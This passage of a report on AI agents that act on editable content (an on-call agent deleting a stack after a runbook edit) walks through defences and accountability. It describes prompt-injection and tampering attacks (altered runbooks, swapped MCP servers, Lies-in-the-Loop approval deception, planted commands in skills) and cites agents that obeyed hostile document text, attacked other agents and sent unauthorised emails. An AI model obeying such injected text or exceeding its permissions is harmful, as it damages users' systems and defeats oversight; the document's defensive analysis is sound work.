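Taneja and Weber draw a comparison with banks, which verify a customer when the account opens and still check every later transfer against limits and the account's past behaviour. The on-call team could set similar limits in the harness, for example:

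- No deletion unless memory use has been above 90% for ten minutes, whatever the runbook says.
- No more than one stack deletion a day, counting all agents and all runs.
- No more than three restarts of one service in an hour, after which the harness wakes an engineer.
- No deletion without a backup from the past 24 hours.

Suppose the company has 20 stacks, and memory use in each passes 60% every afternoon but 95% only about once a year. Under the original runbook, the agent deletes about 20 stacks a year. After the edit, it could delete all 20 in one afternoon. The daily limit alone would reduce the loss to one stack before someone could investigate. The 90% floor would prevent even that on an ordinary day. An attacker who knew about the floor could set the threshold to 91%, leaving only the daily limit and the backup to contain the damage.

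For these checks, the harness should get the memory figure directly from the monitoring system, because a figure in the agent's request may come from the altered page. It also has to store the daily count where the agent can't reset it, or every new run would begin with a count of zero.

Such limits will sometimes block a correct response. If a faulty update damages five stacks at once, the agent can repair only one and must leave the rest to an engineer. The limits also go out of date as the system grows, so someone has to review them, though far less often than the text of a busy wiki.

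### Testing a tool before the agent uses it

ProbeID, the method behind the eleven-week test of MCP tools, also includes a gate that can block a tool during a run. When a builder approves a tool, the gate records the tool's outputs for up to 512 test inputs. Before the agent uses the tool, the gate resends some or all of those inputs and compares the new outputs with the recorded ones. If they differ by more than a set margin, the gate blocks the tool.

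Chen and colleagues tested the gate on 16 tasks that used MCP servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced these servers with altered copies that had the same names and tool descriptions but returned some wrong answers. Afterwards, they sent the agent's calls to the original servers and counted a call as corrupted if the agent had received a value that the original server would not have returned. They couldn't check some calls this way, including those that returned images, so the first row of the table gives the number they could check.

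| Result with the altered servers | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the researchers could check | 1,476 | 1,159 |
| Corrupted calls | 93 (6.3%) | 20 (1.7%) |
| Tasks with at least one corrupted call | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls the gate blocked | 0 | 102 |
| Task success rate | 100% | 100% |
| Average completion score, out of 10 | 7.89 | 7.97 |

All 102 blocked calls were to tools whose behaviour had changed. With the original servers in place, the gate blocked nothing. Blocking therefore seems to have interfered little with the agent's work, but the last two rows are weak evidence for this. The success rate was also 100% when the agent received 93 wrong values, so it evidently doesn't capture this harm. The same model that powered the agent also produced the completion score.

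The remaining 20 corrupted calls were all to one of two tools whose test inputs never triggered the altered behaviour. One of these tools works on stored mathematical objects, but its test inputs named objects that nobody had created, so the original and altered versions both reported that the object didn't exist.

The gate made 126,428 test calls to check tools during the run in the table. A version that required identical answers and used at most 32 inputs per check made only 8,412, and left 22 corrupted calls and eight affected tasks. Chen and colleagues chose those settings after seeing earlier results, so the settings might work less well on new tools. Legitimate updates also create work, because someone has to check each rejected tool and record its new answers. In another experiment, the gate rejected all 16 tools whose answers changed when their error messages were reworded.

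ProbeID's gate tests tools, not instructions, so it doesn't solve the problem of the altered runbook. Comparing the wiki page with a recorded copy would amount to pinning the page. The gate might protect the tool that reports memory use. If that tool began to report 96% when the true figure was 60%, the agent could delete a healthy stack while following an unaltered runbook. But live readings change constantly, and the gate is weak on tools whose answers vary. For one weather tool, it accepted a replacement that changed every answer. The gate also has to run a tool to test it, so the team could test "delete stack" only on a copy of the system.

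A similar test could cover the whole agent, although Chen and colleagues did not try this. Whenever the runbook changed, the harness would give the new text to an agent in a simulated system, send it alerts at 50%, 70% and 96% memory use, and compare its actions with those it took under the previous text. If the new text set the threshold at 60%, the test would reveal an unexpected deletion at 70%. The test would miss an instruction that applied only on a certain date or only to a service missing from the simulation.

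### Asking a person to approve the action

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a risky command. The person usually sees a description that the agent has written. An attacker who controls the agent can therefore have it describe a harmless change to the settings while it runs something else. Researchers at the security company Checkmarx demonstrated this in 2025 and named it Lies-in-the-Loop. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, proposes a requirement called Consent Integrity to prevent it. An approval system meets the requirement if it satisfies four conditions:

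- A trusted program outside the agent produces the description from the actual command and ignores the agent's account of it.
- The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as permanent deletion, access to passwords, or data leaving the computer.
- The person sees and answers the request through a channel that the agent can't draw on or answer itself.
- The approval covers only that exact action, so if the command changes, the system refuses to run it.

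Weng takes the idea from digital signatures and from hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, which display the details of a payment on their own screen in case someone has tampered with the computer. Agents are harder to handle because a command's effect may not be visible, for instance when it runs a script whose contents don't appear on the screen. Weng therefore sets an achievable requirement, that the trusted program tell the person when it can't work out what a command does.

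With the altered runbook, the screen would correctly show the agent's request to delete the stack, and the agent would correctly cite the runbook as the reason. All four conditions hold, and an engineer who has just woken up may well approve. The engineer most needs to know that someone added the instruction four days ago and nobody has reviewed it. Consent Integrity doesn't require the screen to show this, but the harness could add the instruction's source, the date of its last change and the changed lines.

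Each approval request also interrupts someone, and people who receive too many may approve them without reading, a problem called approval fatigue. Ashley Zlatinov, head of product public policy at Anthropic, said in a webinar covered by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that an agent asking for consent before every access might interrupt the user every 15 or 20 seconds. Zlatinov compared the likely result to how people dismiss cookie banners, and suggested asking only in the areas of highest risk.

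Weng's prototype shows how hard it can be to reduce the number of approval requests safely. It allows a command without asking only if the command uses programs on a trusted list and seems harmless. Weng tested it on 1,330 ways of abusing ordinary programs, taken from a public catalogue, and on 28,798 examples of normal use from another. It let 10.0% of the abusive commands through without asking, all of them involving trusted programs. It asked for approval of 95.9% of the normal commands and was unable to inspect 87.0% of them. A longer trusted list would reduce the number of requests but let more abuse through.

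The commands in both catalogues count equally, however common they are in practice, so an actual user might see a smaller share of requests. The experiment involved no people, so it doesn't show how quickly anyone stops reading. Weng also assumed rather than built two essential parts: the protected channel to the person and a way to ensure that every action passes through the trusted program.

An on-call agent can avoid much of this difficulty. Its tools have named operations, so the trusted program can recognize "delete stack" without decoding a complicated command. If the harness prompts the engineer only about deletions, and the system needs about 20 a year, the engineer gets a request every two or three weeks. A sudden increase would be a reason to look at the runbook.

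### Why the model's own judgement is not enough

Letting the model decide whether an instruction looks safe could reduce interruptions, but *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against relying on it. The researchers collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. Automated analysis flagged 848 that might pass outside input to a dangerous operation. From 827 of these, the researchers randomly sampled 200 (88 written in Python and 112 in JavaScript).

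An agent then used each skill while processing outside content that stood in for an attacker-controlled source, such as a web page or an email. The researchers had planted a harmless test command in this content but left the skills, which came from honest authors, as published. In 97 of the 200 cases (48.5%), the agent ran the planted command in at least one trial.

The sample came from the 1.7% of skills that the analysis had flagged, so the result doesn't show that half of all skills are dangerous. The skills themselves were also rarely the cause. In 95 of the 97 cases, the agent copied the planted text into its own command line, and the computer ran it before the skill started. The command reached a flaw in the skill in only ten cases, or 5.0% of the sample.

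The model's caution depended on how the text looked. In a pilot with 18 skills, it tended to replace a suspicious city name with an ordinary one, which made the planted command harmless, but it passed web addresses and dates along unchanged. In the main test, 21 skills became exploitable only when the outside content included an instruction to copy the text exactly. The model was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the 48.5% figure is a poor guide to current agents. The larger GPT-4o, tested on five skills, refused recognisable code but still accepted values that looked ordinary.

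A better model would probably catch more planted commands, but both runbook edits look like ordinary instructions.

Changing the agent's tools helped much more than the model's caution. Li, Guo and colleagues repeated the 97 successful attacks with the original tool and with one that passed the same text to the skill without letting the computer interpret it as a command. The planted command ran in 92 cases with the original tool and 10 with the new one. The model was equally susceptible with both tools, but with the new one its mistake usually had no effect.

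For the on-call agent, source rules and numerical limits are the best place to start, because they work even if neither the model nor the engineer notices the edit. The table compares all the controls.

| Control | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed before reading | Added actions that the program doesn't contain | Changed values, such as a 60% threshold, and wrong choices among existing steps | New steps wait until someone changes the program |
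| Privileged actions only from approved sources | A deletion line on the live page, whoever wrote it | Harm from actions that live text may trigger | The harness must track sources, and new deletion steps wait for review |
| Limits on values and frequency | Deletion at 60%, mass deletion and endless restarts | Harm within the limits, such as one deletion at 91% | Some real emergencies have to wait for an engineer |
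| ProbeID's gate | Tools that answer test inputs differently from before | Edits to instructions, and changes the inputs don't reach | Up to 512 test calls per check, and new recordings after honest updates |
| Approval screen that shows the real action | Misleading descriptions and commands swapped after approval | Accurate requests that a tired or uninformed person approves | Interruptions, which lead to approval fatigue if they are frequent |
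| The model's own judgement | Some obvious attacks | Instructions that look ordinary | Little effort, but no dependable protection |

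## How can it be shown which text caused an action?

None of these controls catches every edit, so someone will eventually have to work out what an agent read before it did harm. Suppose the on-call team leaves its runbook live, with no hash check. A colleague adds the deletion line on 20 March, and at 3 a.m. on 24 March the agent deletes a stack. To hold anyone to account, the team has to show that the agent received the page with the new line and that the line changed what it did. Srivastava recommends recording which version of which source authorised each action. Researchers have mostly worked on prevention. Of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey, only one is mainly about provenance and audit records.

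### What the record has to contain

| What to record | In the invented case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The runbook's full address, after any redirects | Which source the agent used |
| Time | 24 March, 03:02:11 | When the harness fetched the page |
| Exact text | The page as the model received it | What the agent read |
| Hash | The text's SHA-256 value | Whether the stored copy is still the same |
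| Signature | None, as this wiki doesn't sign pages | Who issued the text |
| Approval relied on | The builder's approval of the address, with no version | Whether anyone had authorised this text |
| Agent and model version | The harness release, the exact model and its settings | What to run again in a test |
| Rest of the context | The alert, the standing instructions, earlier tool results | What else could have led to the deletion |
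| Action and result | "Delete stack", the stack's name, the system's reply | What the agent did |

The last row needs the stack's name as well as the type of action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that a draft internet standard for agent identity lists seven minimum audit fields, including the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. The record should also show what the tool received. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) notes that if software between the model and the tool altered the call, an investigator who reads only the model's request and the result will wrongly blame the model.

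A hash without the stored text is weak evidence. If the harness kept only the hash of the 3 a.m. page, the team can compare it with the approved version's hash and learn that the texts differed, but can't recover the page's text from its hash. The team could hash every saved version of the page and look for a match, but this fails if the wiki assembled the page from several parts or if someone has deleted the matching version.

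Fetching the page again in the morning may mislead too. A colleague may have corrected it by then, or an attacker may have restored the original. Finding the deletion line at 9 a.m. also doesn't prove that it was there at 3 a.m.

The wiki's edit history is better, but it records what editors saved, which may differ from what the server sent to the agent. A cache may have supplied an older copy, or the server may return different text to programs than to browsers. If the page belongs to a vendor, the vendor also controls the history and may be the party under suspicion. The history is most useful alongside the agent's own record. If the 20 March version has the same hash as the text the harness logged, the two records support each other.

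Ordinary logs often lack the entry needed to trace an action to the text that caused it. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an analyst investigating a research agent that had produced a false report. The agent's log contained its plan and the web pages it had visited, which pointed to a poisoned document in its knowledge base. But the log didn't contain the program call that had loaded the document, and the analyst still had 1,518 candidate calls to inspect. The paper's tool identified the right call in all eight incidents studied. It works only for applications whose code fixes the order of steps, not for agents like the on-call one, where the model decides what to do next. If nobody logged the call's inputs, finding the call shows developers where to add logging but doesn't recover the document.

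### How a hash-chained log works

In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Metere requires one for every decision about whether an agent may act. For the deleted stack, it would work like this:

1. Request: the agent asks to delete the stack, giving the stack's name and its reasons, and the runtime adds a request entry.
2. Decision: a person or program that the operator has chosen approves or refuses. The runtime adds the answer and who gave it.
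3. Execution: if the answer is yes, the runtime deletes the stack and adds an entry for success or failure.
4. Linking: the three entries share a request number, so an auditor can read them together. Each also contains the hash of whatever entry came just before it in the log.
5. Check: anyone who can read the log recomputes the hashes from the start and looks for a mismatch.

Metere doesn't give a formula for the hashes, but *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a separate authorisation service for agents, does. Entry number n has the hash

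h(n) = SHA-256(h(n − 1), n, contents of entry n).

Suppose someone changes entry 57 from "delete" to "restart". Its hash changes, but entry 58 still contains the old hash, so the check fails. To hide the change, the person would have to rewrite every entry from 57 to the end.

Metere's log covers actions, so the on-call team would need to add an entry for the runbook with its address, time and hash, and store the text elsewhere. Metere already requires hashes of the old and new content when an agent tries to edit a skill.

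The chain alone doesn't protect against someone who controls the log's storage, because they can rewrite the whole log and recompute every hash. Metere leaves this attack out of scope. The remedy in aiAuthZ is to regularly copy the latest hash to a place that the log's operator can't alter.

The chain also can't prove that any entry was true when the runtime wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent's harness a hash-chained log and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

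Those 14 omissions show that an intact chain may still be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for a hash-chained log, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes monitors outside the agent that number every event on a channel such as tool calls, so that a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence. The numbering cannot reveal actions on channels that have no monitor.

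Metere suggests checking that every change to the agent's files matches an approved log entry, and that every approved entry matches a change. In 27,000 simulated runs, this check detected every planted fault and raised no false alarms. But it considers only the type of action and its target, so it would not flag the deleted stack, because the log contains an approved entry for that deletion.

### Why someone else should keep a record too

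In all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, the harness alone writes the record of a run. These records can contain errors even without an attacker. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left some of the model's tool calls out of the record. It had rejected the replies containing those calls and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

Dai and colleagues therefore kept another log outside the harness, covering its traffic with the model and the programs it ran. They set the rules for comparing the two records in advance, then tested them on 84 new runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. It gave no false reports of invented or rewritten entries in the 84 unaltered records, though it did find SWE-agent's missing calls. The model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls matched the outside log exactly.

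If the on-call team logged traffic with the model, the log would contain the runbook as the model received it, which is the best available evidence of what the agent read. To tell whether the harness had altered the page on the way, the team would also need to log the wiki's replies.

An outside record also determines which claims the team can defend. Suppose it says that every deletion in March followed an approved runbook. Zhao and colleagues distinguish three possible verdicts on such a claim:

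- Contradicted: the records establish one deletion that broke the rule.
- Supported: the records show that they cover every deletion, and each one complied.
- Undecidable: a necessary record is missing, and the auditor should say which.

Zhao and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that an agent's own log can never support such a claim, even if signed, because the agent could have left out a violation without changing anything else. In their constructed example, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail server delivered four from the same account. For deletions, the agent's log could be compared with the cloud provider's log in the same way.

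### Replaying the run with the old and the new text

A complete record shows that the agent read the new line before it deleted the stack, but the model might have deleted the stack anyway, for instance because the alert looked severe. The model's own explanation can't settle whether the line caused the deletion. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, warn that providers increasingly show only summaries of a model's reasoning, and that these may leave out what influenced the answer.

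Tracing where an action's details came from doesn't show which text caused the action either. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a defence that records whether each value in a tool call came from the user or from retrieved text. Here the stack's name might come from the alert, even though the decision to delete came from the runbook.

A more direct test is to repeat the run with the old and new versions of the runbook page. The team restores everything the model had before it read the page and replaces the real tools with simulated ones, so that no more stacks are lost. It then runs the agent many times with each version, changing nothing else.

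In an invented example, the agent deletes the stack in 2 of 50 runs with the old text (4%) and in 41 of 50 with the new text (82%). The 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 13% and 69% to 90%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The edit raised the deletion rate by about 78 percentage points.

We can also estimate the probability that this deletion would not have happened without the edit. In 100 runs with each text, the new text leads to about 82 deletions and the old text to about 4, so at most 4 of the 82 would have happened anyway. The other 78 or more, about 95%, would not have happened without the edit. With the least favourable ends of both intervals, this is still about 80%. If the old text had produced 38 deletions instead of 2, there would be little reason to blame the edit, even though the agent had certainly read it.

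The two deletions with the old text also matter, because at one such alert a week, a 4% rate means about two deletions a year even with a runbook nobody has tampered with.

Replaying each version once would not be enough to show which text caused an action. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restored 143 recorded runs of agents doing simulated office work to an earlier point, then let the agent continue five times from its original action. In 40 of the 143 runs, at least two of the five attempts ended differently from the recorded run.

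Canale and Soulis use replay to test whether a model can find and correct an agent's mistake. They replace one action with the model's correction, let the agent continue, and subtract the success rate with the original action from the success rate with the correction. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 points. The test identifies a correction that would have rescued the run, but the action it replaced may not have caused the failure.

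*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) comes closer to answering the runbook question. Its method can replace a tool's output, such as a fetched page, and have the agent make all its later decisions again. Shah checked the method's estimates on small artificial models with known causes, not on real incidents. *AgentSentry* (2026), a different system from Agent-Sentry, makes a similar comparison during a run. It repeats the agent's next decision with the original tool output and with a cleaned version, without carrying out either action.

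### Where a replay can mislead

The model may have changed since the incident. *NovaFabric* (2026), the documentation for a program that records agent runs, describes the problem: "It worked yesterday, it fails today, and I cannot replay yesterday." If the provider has withdrawn the model, the team can test only its successor, and finding no deletions with either text would be weak evidence of what happened on 24 March. Shah notes that even an unchanged hosted model can give different answers to the same input at its least random setting, which is another reason to use many runs. A model on the team's own computer can repeat a run exactly.

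The environment may also have changed. The team can feed the agent the memory readings from that night, but if the agent takes a new path in the replay and requests a reading that it never requested in the original run, the team has no recorded answer to give it. Canale and Soulis avoid this problem with a simulated office that they can restore exactly. Before they change anything, they confirm that it reproduces every earlier response byte for byte. Few companies have such a copy of their live systems.

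Several sources may also have changed at once. Suppose the new runbook says to delete a stack when memory use passes the vendor's recommended limit, and the vendor has just lowered that limit. The team tests all four combinations and gets these invented deletion rates:

| | Old vendor page | New vendor page |
|---|---|---|
| Old runbook | 4% | 4% |
| New runbook | 4% | 82% |

Restoring either old page removes the whole 78-point increase, so each edit seems responsible for all of it, and the two effects add up to 156 points. Shah handles such cases with the Shapley value, which averages each change's effect over every order in which the changes could have occurred. Here it assigns 39 points to each edit. The Shapley value measures how much each edit contributed to the deletions, not whether the person who made it did anything wrong.

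The number of combinations doubles with each additional changed source. Twelve changed sources have 4,096 combinations, and running each one 50 times would take 204,800 runs. Shah samples the combinations instead, which takes fewer runs but is less precise.

### What it costs to keep the text

Disk space is a modest part of the overhead. The outside log that Dai and colleagues kept was 2.78 times the size of the records it checked, and they calculate that 1.08 times would have been enough. Storing each version of a page once and referring to it by its hash can save space.

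Confidentiality is a bigger problem. A runbook may contain engineers' phone numbers or a password pasted in by mistake, and the rest of the context may include customers' messages. The archive keeps all of this even after the wiki's editors remove it, and an intruder who reaches the archive gets everything in one place. Cai and colleagues report that developers sometimes turn off full logging because of privacy concerns and the load it puts on the system.

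Encryption reduces the risk. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries by default and lets the operator disclose individual events to an auditor. In *aiAuthZ*, the operator can permanently erase old contents and the chain still passes its check, because it covers hashes of the contents, not the contents themselves. After erasure, the team can still show that a decision took place and can identify the text if someone else has a copy. Without such a copy, it can no longer read the text or replay the run.

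The team therefore has to decide how long it may need to keep the text, within any period the law sets. Srivastava warns, for example, that the effect of an altered threshold may become visible only across many runs. If the team erases runbook text after 30 days, it may lose the early versions before anyone thinks to compare them.

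## Who should answer when changed content leads to harm?

Suppose an edit to the runbook made the agent delete a stack that held the only copy of a customer's order records. Replaying the run can show that the edit caused the deletion, but not who should answer for the loss. The customer may want someone to accept the blame, someone to pay, and someone to explain what happened and stop it happening again, and these obligations can fall on different people.

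People are to blame if they deserve criticism for acting badly or carelessly. They can owe compensation without being to blame, as when parents pay for a window that their small child broke. Whoever has the records and can change the system has the duty to explain and repair, even if they did nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that after a failure, people expect an account of what happened, and that responsibility is harder to assign when the system is complex.

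In *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, the legal philosopher Coleman (2005) separates the reasons a victim has a claim to repair from the reasons a particular person has a duty to pay. For example, an insurer could pay the customer although it had nothing to do with the runbook. Coleman helped to popularise this distinction but regrets its influence, because it encouraged people to treat the law of compensation as a replaceable tool for managing costs. His concern applies here, because a careless builder is still to blame and still has to fix the agent even if an insurer pays the customer.

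The agent itself can't answer for the harm. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so liability can't deter it.

### Could it be that nobody is responsible?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that sometimes nobody can justly answer for what a machine has done. People are responsible for an action only if they have control over it, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives. The manual for an ordinary machine gives its operator this control by describing what the machine will do. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode.

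Machines that keep learning after their sale don't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings while in use. Nobody else had enough control over the lift either. In Matthias's analysis, the programmer has handed part of the control over the machine to its surroundings.

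A builder who connects an agent to a live wiki does something similar, and can truthfully say afterwards that nobody could have predicted the deletion line. But that line differs from the lift's new settings because a person wrote it, in plain words that anyone could have read beforehand. Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct a system whose knowledge is in readable form.

The builder also didn't need to predict the line, because limits on deletions work even against text that nobody foresaw. Matthias gives little weight to general knowledge of risks. In his view, knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't help settle who is responsible for an error, because it guarantees nothing about any one lift. This reasoning may excuse the manufacturer for one particular delay, but it doesn't excuse a builder who knew that wiki pages change and still let any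 future version of one destroy a running system. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might answer for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

Matthias also assumes that society needs learning machines because simpler ones can't do the work. A company may well need an agent on call at night, but it usually doesn't need one that deletes stacks based on unreviewed text. The responsibility gap for live content is therefore fairly narrow. It covers cases in which everyone took reasonable precautions and harm still occurred. Matthias's example of a blameless accident is a technician who steers a Mars rover from Earth, with a 20-minute signal delay and a sandstorm blocking the view, and loses it in a hole, in which case society as a whole bears the cost.

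### What it takes for a human to be in control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons introduced the demand for "meaningful human control", meaning that humans should stay in control of decisions to use force and be responsible for them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turn this demand into two conditions, tracking and tracing, that any autonomous system must meet.

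A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour changes with the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The on-call agent has a similar weakness. It follows the page, which usually matches what the team has reason to want. After a harmful edit, the page no longer matches, but the agent still follows it. If an attacker made the edit, the agent's behaviour now closely tracks the attacker's reasons instead of the team's.

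The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use who can understand both what the system may do and that others may hold them to account for it. This person doesn't have to be present when the harm occurs. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for the crash because they chose to drink. Similarly, the on-call team may have been asleep at 3 a.m., but someone had decided months before to let a wiki page trigger deletions.

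Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe how responsibility can be lost between two groups. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will use it only where it is safe, while commanders accept responsibility for using it but overestimate what it can do. The same problem can easily arise with a wiki. The engineers who write a runbook know that a deletion is dangerous without a backup check, but they don't know that an agent will follow the runbook literally. The agent's builder knows that the agent uses the page, but assumes that whatever the engineers write is safe to follow. A notice at the top of the page saying that an agent acts on it and naming the person in charge would fix much of this with almost no effort.

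Their discussion of aircraft helps divide duties between builder and deployer. A pilot should check before a flight that the aircraft's automatic systems will allow the right action in an emergency, and the designers should make that check possible. Similarly, a deployer who buys an agent should ask which sources it reads and what those sources could make it do. If the builder never documented them, the builder is largely at fault for the deployer's ignorance.

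Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the context determine how much responsiveness these conditions require. The conditions do show that control requires more than having a person nearby. Control over live content consists of four abilities: seeing, refusing, limiting and reversing it. An engineer can't do any of these while asleep, but a builder can set limits long before.

### Six reasons for making someone answer

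The most obvious reason to blame whoever added the deletion line is that they controlled the text and could have left the line out. That is enough to condemn an attacker, but it is too harsh on a colleague who added the line for human readers, had never heard of the agent, and had no control over what the line would set in motion.

The builder made the changed content dangerous by choosing where the agent gets its instructions and what it has the power to do. Without that choice, the new line on the wiki would not have affected the agent. A deployer shares in that choice if it gives the agent stronger credentials than the builder recommended. The choice doesn't prove the builder was careless, since the source may have been reliable and the agent's powers modest, but it is a good reason to expect the builder to explain the setup.

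Foresight matters mainly for blame. Few builders could foresee a particular edit, but public measurements of MCP servers and skills now show that approved sources often change, so a builder can't reasonably claim to be surprised that one did. A vendor whose server logs record thousands of requests a day from agents can also foresee that a wrong command on its page may run without a human reading it first.

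Under the economic approach, whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply should answer for it. The approach comes from Guido Calabresi's 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. As Coleman summarises it, society should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. It isn't worth spending $100 to prevent an expected loss of $50.

In an invented example, altered text on one page costs each company that reads it an expected $20,000 a year. A builder can limit deletions for $3,000 a year, which prevents 90% of the loss. The page's publisher can have an expert review every edit for $60,000 a year, which prevents 70%. If the two precautions work independently, using both leaves 3% of the loss. The table adds the cost of the precautions to the remaining losses.

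| Precaution | Total yearly cost if one company reads the page | Total yearly cost if 1,000 companies read it |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $20 million |
| Each builder limits deletions | $5,000 | $5 million |
| The publisher reviews every edit | $66,000 | $6.06 million |
| Both | $63,600 | $3.66 million |

If one agent fetches instructions from a page, only the agent's builder should take precautions against harmful changes. If 1,000 agents do, the publisher should too, because a single review by the publisher then protects all of them. The operator of a widely used documentation service therefore bears more responsibility than the editor of an obscure wiki who makes the same mistake.

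Least-cost prevention is a good way to decide who should take precautions, but it is less suited to deciding who has wronged whom, and it is a poor guide to fairness. Suppose the customer could have kept its own copy of the order records for $500 a year. On cost alone, the customer might be the best party to take precautions, and therefore to bear the loss, even though it never chose the agent or knew that one existed. Coleman considers the treatment of justice and fairness the weakest part of Calabresi's book. He also objects that Calabresi changed the subject from whether one person should compensate another to what society should do about accidents in general.

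Profiting from an agent is a stronger reason to owe compensation for the harm it causes than to be blamed for it. A company that saves the wages of a night shift by running an agent shouldn't leave its customers to pay for the agent's mistakes. But if profit were the only test, too many people would be responsible, since customers may benefit from lower prices and the cloud provider may profit from renting out the servers. A volunteer who carelessly maintains a popular skill for free would also be excused.

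Finally, someone may have promised to keep the source reliable. A vendor that advertises a page as ready for agents and promises notice of any change has invited builders to rely on it. So has a marketplace that says it checks its skills. A promise like this can justify blame and compensation, but only for what it covers. A promise to scan each skill once, before listing it, does not cover the pages that the skill links to.

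### When control is split among many companies

Several of these reasons can apply to more than one company at once. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent's behaviour as the joint product of the firm that trained the model, the firm that hosts it, the developer who built the software around it, the suppliers of its tools and data, and the user. Someone who can edit a document the agent reads may also influence its behaviour. In one experiment they cite, agents followed hostile instructions in an outside document that other people could edit, then attacked other agents, removed users and sent emails without permission.

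With so many contributors, a victim may find it hard to prove whose decision caused the harm. Cheong and colleagues note that a bad output might come from poor testing, a risk that somebody knowingly took, or a deliberate trade-off, and that an outsider can rarely tell which. Making everyone liable would include firms with little practical control. Cheong and colleagues prefer to place liability with the party best able to manage the risk, and suggest presuming against that party when the evidence is unclear.

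*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier anonymous draft, takes a more sweeping position. It uses the example of a literary agency, LitAI, whose AI agents pitch authors' books to publishers. It concludes that LitAI should take full responsibility for whatever its AI agents do, because the agents can't bear any themselves. This usefully gives a harmed author one company to turn to. But LitAI may have bought its software from a builder who hid a dangerous source, so LitAI should still be able to recover money from that builder after paying the author.

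When live content leads to harm, the model's developer is usually less responsible than the builder. A model that follows a runbook has done what the builder asked, and the developer didn't choose the page or the credentials. The developer is more responsible if it sold the model by claiming that it could recognise tampered instructions.

### Blaming the person nearest the accident

Splitting control can also lead people to blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human with limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

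One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Within two weeks, a front-page newspaper headline blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored clogged filters for weeks. Elish argues that attention to the operators' mistakes hid the people who had designed the control room and run the plant. She finds the same mismatch in aviation: "While control has been effectively distributed, responsibility has not scaled accordingly."

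An on-call engineer is an obvious candidate to answer for the harm. If the harness wakes her and she approves the deletion, the log will show her name. Before blaming her, an investigator should ask whether the screen showed that the instruction was new and unreviewed, whether she had time to check it, and whether she could have refused without getting into trouble. If not, she was doing little more than pressing a button when a light came on, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't count as control.

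The colleague who edited the page is exposed to blame too, because the wiki's history records who made the edit, when, and the exact words. A builder's failure to set a limit isn't recorded there. Detailed logs can make blame less fair if they record only what people did and not which safeguards were missing.

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians who operated it escaped most of the blame. They could detect the fault only through patients' reports of pain. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. Elish studies how the public and the press assign blame, mostly in the United States, and a handful of famous accidents can't show how often they get it wrong. But the contrast suggests that a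 company should examine the whole system before it blames anyone.

### An insider edits the internal runbook

When a team builds its own agent, the builder, the deployer and the publisher of the instructions it fetches all belong to one company. The customer can expect that company to explain the harm and pay for it, whoever changed the content.

Within the company, an editor's blame depends largely on motive. An employee who adds the line to cause damage is fully to blame, while one who adds it in good faith is hardly to blame if nobody had told them that an agent reads the page. In both cases, the builder is to blame for letting a page that most of the staff can edit trigger unlimited deletions.

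### A vendor publishes an honest mistake

Suppose a vendor's page gives a command for clearing a cache, but the command deletes customer data. The vendor can object that it never agreed to instruct agents and wrote the page for engineers, who are expected to think about a command before running it.

The strength of that objection depends on the mistake. If a careful engineer would have noticed the error, for instance because the next paragraph described the command correctly, the builder who took the engineer out of the process bears most of the responsibility. If a careful engineer would also have run the command, the vendor failed the readers it agreed to serve, and an agent's involvement doesn't excuse that. The vendor also bears more responsibility once it knows that many agents follow the page or starts advertising the page to their builders. In every case, the vendor should correct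 the page quickly and warn its customers.

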